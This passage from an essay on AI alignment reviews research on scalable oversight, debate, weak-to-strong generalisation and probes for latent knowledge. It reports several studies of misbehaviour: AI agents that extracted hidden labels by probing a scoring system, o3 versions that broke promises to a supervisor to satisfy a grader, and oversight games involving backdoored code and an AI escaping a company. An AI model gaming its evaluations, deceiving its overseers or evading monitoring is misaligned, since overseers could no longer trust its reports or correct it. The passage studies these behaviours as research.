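Quantilisers and KL penalties avoid full maximisation, as would Turner's agent if it considered only a few plans. Current language models may not fully maximise an objective either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer learns, so the model isn't explicitly maximising any outcome. The paper leaves open whether such a model could behave as if it were.

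Researchers who want an AI to use human concepts could reject the claim that the designers must supply so much information. A system that already knows what people mean by a safe dam may need only a short instruction. In the paper's model, all the proxy's information about r* has to come from the designers. But people have built dams, hospitals and courts partly to get what they want, so an AI can learn about their preferences by studying the world. As with the diamond in the vault, the difficulty is getting the AI to act on what it has learned.

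A pessimistic score computed from the same ratings contains no more information about r* than those ratings do. The theorem still applies if the agent fully maximises a fixed score of this kind. Pessimism helps if people know that some broad, reachable kind of outcome is acceptable, or if the agent can hand the decision to a mentor. An agent with incomplete preferences also needs an acceptable default.

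### What would settle the question

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance at what point optimising an imperfect objective becomes harmful. Training always leaves some difference between the intended goal and the model's behaviour. Unless researchers can describe that difference mathematically, they can't tell whether it is harmless or will lead to disaster. Maier and colleagues consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default.

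There are good reasons for caution, but the evidence doesn't show that it should be the default. Normally distributed errors can be harmless, the reward models that were measured had light-tailed scores, and a curve fitted to smaller samples of replies correctly predicted results for samples 60 times as large. But that curve came from experiments in which a gold model could score every reply, and developers have no such model when people cannot judge the outcomes.

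A more decisive experiment would fix the number of human judgements used to build the objective, then train increasingly capable agents to optimise it. The tasks would need true results that stay hidden during training but become known later, such as whether a piece of software fails within a year. If true value levelled off above its starting point even for the most capable agents, an imperfect objective would be much less dangerous than the information bound suggests. If more capable agents pushed true value below its starting point sooner, developers would have strong reason to change the objective or limit the agent.

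The experiment should also vary the number of situations the agents might face. If the judgements needed to prevent a fall grew in proportion to that number, the independence condition would be a fair approximation. If a few thousand judgements were enough for millions of situations, people's preferences would generalise much better than the theorem assumes. Researchers should try to predict the turning point from familiar outputs before seeing the hidden results, because developers would have to do the same in practice. Even so, the experiment could include only outcomes that somebody can eventually check.

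## Whether judgement can be extended to what people cannot check

Developers might be able to score outcomes that people can't judge unaided, either by helping the rater or by training an AI on easier cases. With enough help, a rater who wrongly believes that a dam's gates will open might still score the dam's safety report correctly. Help fails if the rater still believes the gates will open. Developers could also train an AI on reports the rater can judge, such as those on small farm dams, and hope that what it learns carries over to large dams. This training fails if the AI learns something that matches good judgement about farm dams but not about large ones.

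### A proof that nobody has to read

In mathematics, people already rely on work that is far too long to check themselves. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof has 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. But it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of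 the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A program can check each step of a formal proof by applying fixed rules, so a more capable prover has no better chance of getting an invalid step accepted. People still have to judge whether the formal statement being proved matches the intended one, such as the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is a tiny part of the proof.

A proof checker like Lean could be used for human preferences only if someone first wrote down, in a formal language, what makes an outcome acceptable. For the dam, nobody knows how to write that objective. Lean could check a proof that the gates open in a mathematical model, but people would still have to measure whether the real gates match the model and judge whether protecting a city from drought is worth flooding a hamlet. A more capable system may get better at influencing that judgement.

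Tasks with a mechanical checker are still useful for studying judges. Researchers can hide the checker's result, ask a judge for a verdict with and without help, and then see which verdicts were right.

### Adding a critic

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in 2024 Khan and colleagues found gains when the judge could not see the passage a question was about but debaters could quote from it. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge had all the information. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters giving the judge missing evidence rather than from better checking.

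In the study's own experiments, from May 2026, only the correct answer was hidden from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another instance of that model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argued without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

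The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column shows how many percentage points the debate added to it:

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
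| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairings that gained, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting wrong solutions is the more important error to reduce, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it.

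In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them. This supports the assumption behind recursive reward modelling that evaluating is easier than producing, but the debater's advantage at checking didn't predict where debate would help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead.

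In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. The judge became about as reliable as its critic, so the result depends on having a reliable critic. On a programming problem, the critic can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through that input. But a critic's claim that the dam's gates will jam may be as hard to check as the original report.

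Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A single critique led to the same verdict as a full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. In theory, debate works by narrowing a disagreement over many rounds to one claim that a person can check. These experiments are good evidence that having a critic helps, but they provide little evidence about that mechanism. They also involved no training on the judges' verdicts, so they don't test whether debaters would learn to exploit a judge's errors.

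### When the overseen system is much stronger

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and gave every model a separate rating for each role. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_S − E_O)/400))

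where E_O is the overseer's rating in the game and E_S is the other system's. Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a lead of 400 points wins about ten games in eleven. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to a measure of general ability, the models' scores on the public ranking Chatbot Arena. For a system 400 points above its overseer in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

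| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The success rates generally fall further as the overseen system becomes stronger, and the rate for debate approaches 50 per cent.

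These estimates already allow for oversight in steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Steps can help a lot when the overseer has the advantage at equal ability. Suppose the overseer leads by 800 points when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Overseeing a system 800 points more capable in a single step then succeeds half the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time, and all four succeed 88 per cent of the time. If the other side has the advantage at equal ability, a single step seems to work best, because every extra step is another chance to fail.

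In the debate game, greater ability helped judges but did not make debaters harder to judge. In the code game, it hardly improved the overseer's skill but sharply improved the attacker's, because stronger models more often wrote hidden malfunctions that worked. Their working malfunctions were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The models were also playing roles that the researchers had assigned in a prompt. The percentages are therefore a weak guide to how often real oversight would fail, but they are a good reason not to assume that a method that works across a small gap in ability will work across a large one.

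### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Training on cases people can judge raises a different question, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. To find out what the larger model could have achieved, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

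PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90 per cent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only imitates its supervisor gets 0.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues explain that a large model has already learned much from its original training text, so the supervisor only needs to show it which task to do. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25 per cent of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels.

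The results were worse for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to the scoring gap. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the performance gap on this task, and almost never more than 20 per cent. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five percentage points more, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

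Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. A future model will probably have a detailed picture of how people think, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than these students copied a small model's mistakes. The students had also read human-level answers to similar questions in their original training, whereas no text contains superhuman answers for a future model to draw on.

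### AI agents search for a better method

By 2026, AI agents could look for better methods themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a project at Anthropic in which nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. The supervisor had about half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was again to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two human researchers on the project had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

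This is a large improvement on the task where the 2023 methods did worst. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on the correct answers. Some exploited this by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, which revealed the correct label. Developers have no such score for outcomes that nobody can judge. The result shows that a good method exists for these models and data, but not that anyone could have found it without being scored against the correct answers.

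The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers also tried one of the other methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, within the range of chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, and they hadn't tried richer ways of doing so.

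### When something else stands out more than the truth

A related method, developed in 2025, uses no weak supervisor. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and help to predict one another. For small training sets, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. The hope is that truth is the pattern that best fits a model's knowledge.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind, along with methods that are trained on easy questions and then applied to hard ones. They argue that earlier tests were too favourable, because truth was usually the most obvious difference between the examples. In one test, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that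 somebody agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

Rare dangers were also hard to detect. The researchers asked models to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing training examples, at least 99 per cent of which were safe. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A method trained only on simple statements about which number is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. No other method scored above 0.75 with either model.

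The last test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but these methods were about equally confident about both. This is a serious weakness in an objective, because a question such as whether to flood the hamlet may have no settled answer, and the system would still score it as confidently as a mathematics problem.

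Combining methods only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against. The tests covered fairly small models and left out several types of training, so they don't rule out a better method, but they show that high accuracy on standard questions is weak evidence of accuracy on unusual ones.

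### Reading the answer from inside the model

If a model's internal activity encodes the right answer but training has taught it to give a wrong one, researchers may be able to find the right answer in that activity. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created an experimental version of the diamond-in-the-vault problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, for example, a model would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

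The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside the network to predict whether a statement is true, on Alice's examples only and tested it on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict what the model was about to say would have repeated Bob's mistakes, but the best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference between the untruthful and truthful cases. When the probe was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it still recovered 75 per cent. Another method, which looked for unusual internal activity, was also good at flagging Bob's answers without being given any examples of them.

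This is encouraging because it shows that training a model to say something false doesn't necessarily erase its knowledge. However, the researchers had also trained the models on correct answers under Alice's name. Nobody can do that for questions people can't answer, and knowledge acquired in other ways may be harder to find. The mistakes also came from a short period of additional training and followed simple rules. A model that had learned over a long time to predict what its human judges believe might represent those beliefs as clearly as it represents the truth.

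### Siding with the grader

Even if a model knows what people want, training may give it a different goal. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to please its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. More training on cases the grader judges correctly can't favour the first model over the second, because both receive full reward.

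Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

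The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a programming task that was hard to finish without it. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. To compare differences between low and high percentages fairly, the study uses log-odds:

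gap = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the two beliefs. By this measure, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The same pattern appeared in harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or leadership. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change, so the shift wasn't only due to later versions absorbing the documents better. In a separate test, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original model.

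The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. Still, the result gives direct reason for caution about relying on generalisation. A model that behaves well on every case people can judge may have learned to satisfy the judge, in which case nothing ensures that it behaves well when the judge is absent or mistaken. Højmark and colleagues add that safety training might only teach such a model what graders reward in certain settings.

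### Errors that survive review

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, explains why these problems may get worse as AI systems take on harder work. It focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph has no precise criteria, but people do it reliably. It is much harder to decide whether a collection of experiments shows that a new AI is safe, and experts may share the same misconception.

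The paper mainly examines a plan to have AI systems do the research needed to make their successors safe. It assumes that the systems are not trying to sabotage the work, but training on human approval still removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human researcher would make them. For instance, an AI might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later research may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

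People also have to review more work in less time, and much of it may share hidden assumptions. Suppose each of ten reports, taken alone, would triple the odds that the dam is safe. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 59,049. If all ten rely on the same doubtful flood estimate, they may do little more than triple the odds once. Systems with the same training are likely to share errors, so a reviewer could find every report reasonable and still be far too confident.

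Science has often recovered from shared errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction needs feedback and may come too late if people discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system.

Both ways of extending judgement to tasks people cannot check have an important gap. The first is to train a model on easier tasks, which requires some reason to believe that the skill will transfer to harder ones. Nobody can measure that transfer without being able to judge the harder tasks, so researchers would need either a theory that predicts how models generalise or a better way to evaluate those tasks. The second, scalable oversight, offers such a way by splitting a task into parts, but some parts will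 still need difficult judgements. An overseer would also have to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related, and current methods have no satisfactory procedure for that.

This argument shows that a long record of approved work does not establish that the work is correct, but not that people will miss important errors in practice. Splitting up a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and the paper leaves open how often that is true.

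### The case for optimism

An optimist can accept all these failures and still argue that an AI has already learned much of what is good, so supervision has to bring that knowledge out rather than teach it from scratch. In the 2023 experiments, larger students were less likely than smaller ones to copy their supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to do so. The probes found the truth inside models that were giving false answers. If knowledge becomes clearer and easier to draw out as systems become more capable, the problem could become more manageable.

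Help for judges may improve in the same way. The three pairings that gained from debate were the most capable ones in the study, and their judges did check what the critic said. People could also combine several imperfect methods. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe no more accurate than the model's answers or a person's judgement can still be useful if it makes different errors. If a critic misses one in ten false reports and a probe misses one in ten of those, together they miss only one in a hundred.

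AI systems could also do much of the work of finding better methods. Wen and colleagues expect that a general solution to learning from weak supervisors would make it possible to automate research on problems where nobody can grade the results. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had reduced several common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, without making the models less capable. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

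This reply is strong where the main obstacle is that a capable model knows something people don't. It is weaker where training gives the model a reason to hide what it knows or to tell people what they expect to hear. The late versions of o3 could recall what both the grader and the leadership wanted, and often did what the grader wanted. The follow-up also relied on benchmarks and automated audits, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". A critic and a probe together let through only one in a hundred false reports if their errors are independent, which is hard to establish without knowing which reports are false.

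On present evidence, judges with help can assess somewhat more than they could alone, especially when they can check a specific objection. There is much less evidence that good behaviour on judged cases will carry over to cases that nobody can judge. The experiments that recovered most of a model's ability either used correct answers to find the method or had put those answers into the model beforehand.

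### A test with hidden answers

Optimists and pessimists make different predictions about what happens as models improve and their judges do not. To test these predictions, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the judges but that someone else can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests tasks that only experts can judge, and research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended.

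Non-experts would supply all the ratings. One group would rate difficult work without help, another would rate it with help from a critic or a full debate, and a third would rate only easy examples. Researchers would train increasingly capable models on each set of ratings and then have experts grade the models' work on new, difficult tasks. The researchers would have to choose every method and setting before seeing any of the experts' grades, because otherwise they would have the same advantage the Claude agents had.

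Greater accuracy alone would not settle the matter, because a more accurate model can leave just as many serious errors undetected. Suppose one model makes a serious error in 20 per cent of its reports and reviewers miss a fifth of those errors. A better model makes a serious error in 5 per cent, but reviewers miss four fifths of them. In both cases, 4 per cent of all reports contain a serious error that reviewers miss. If that figure fell steadily as models became more capable, the optimists would have good evidence that judgement can be extended. If it stayed level or rose while approval ratings improved, Bowkis and colleagues would be right about where the errors go.

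The researchers should also give copies of each model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, as in the o3 experiments. If a model's work on difficult tasks gets worse when it believes the grader can't detect a certain error, it has learned to satisfy the grader. Its good results on checked work would then be a poor guide to its unchecked work.

For questions of value, an expert's grade can't serve as the correct answer. Researchers could instead ask people again after they have lived with the result, much as the shoppers revised their ratings once they knew whether the television had 8K resolution. Residents might judge the higher dam differently after a drought and a flood. But people in the city and the hamlet could still disagree with each other after years of experience, so researchers would have no single answer to compare with the model's.
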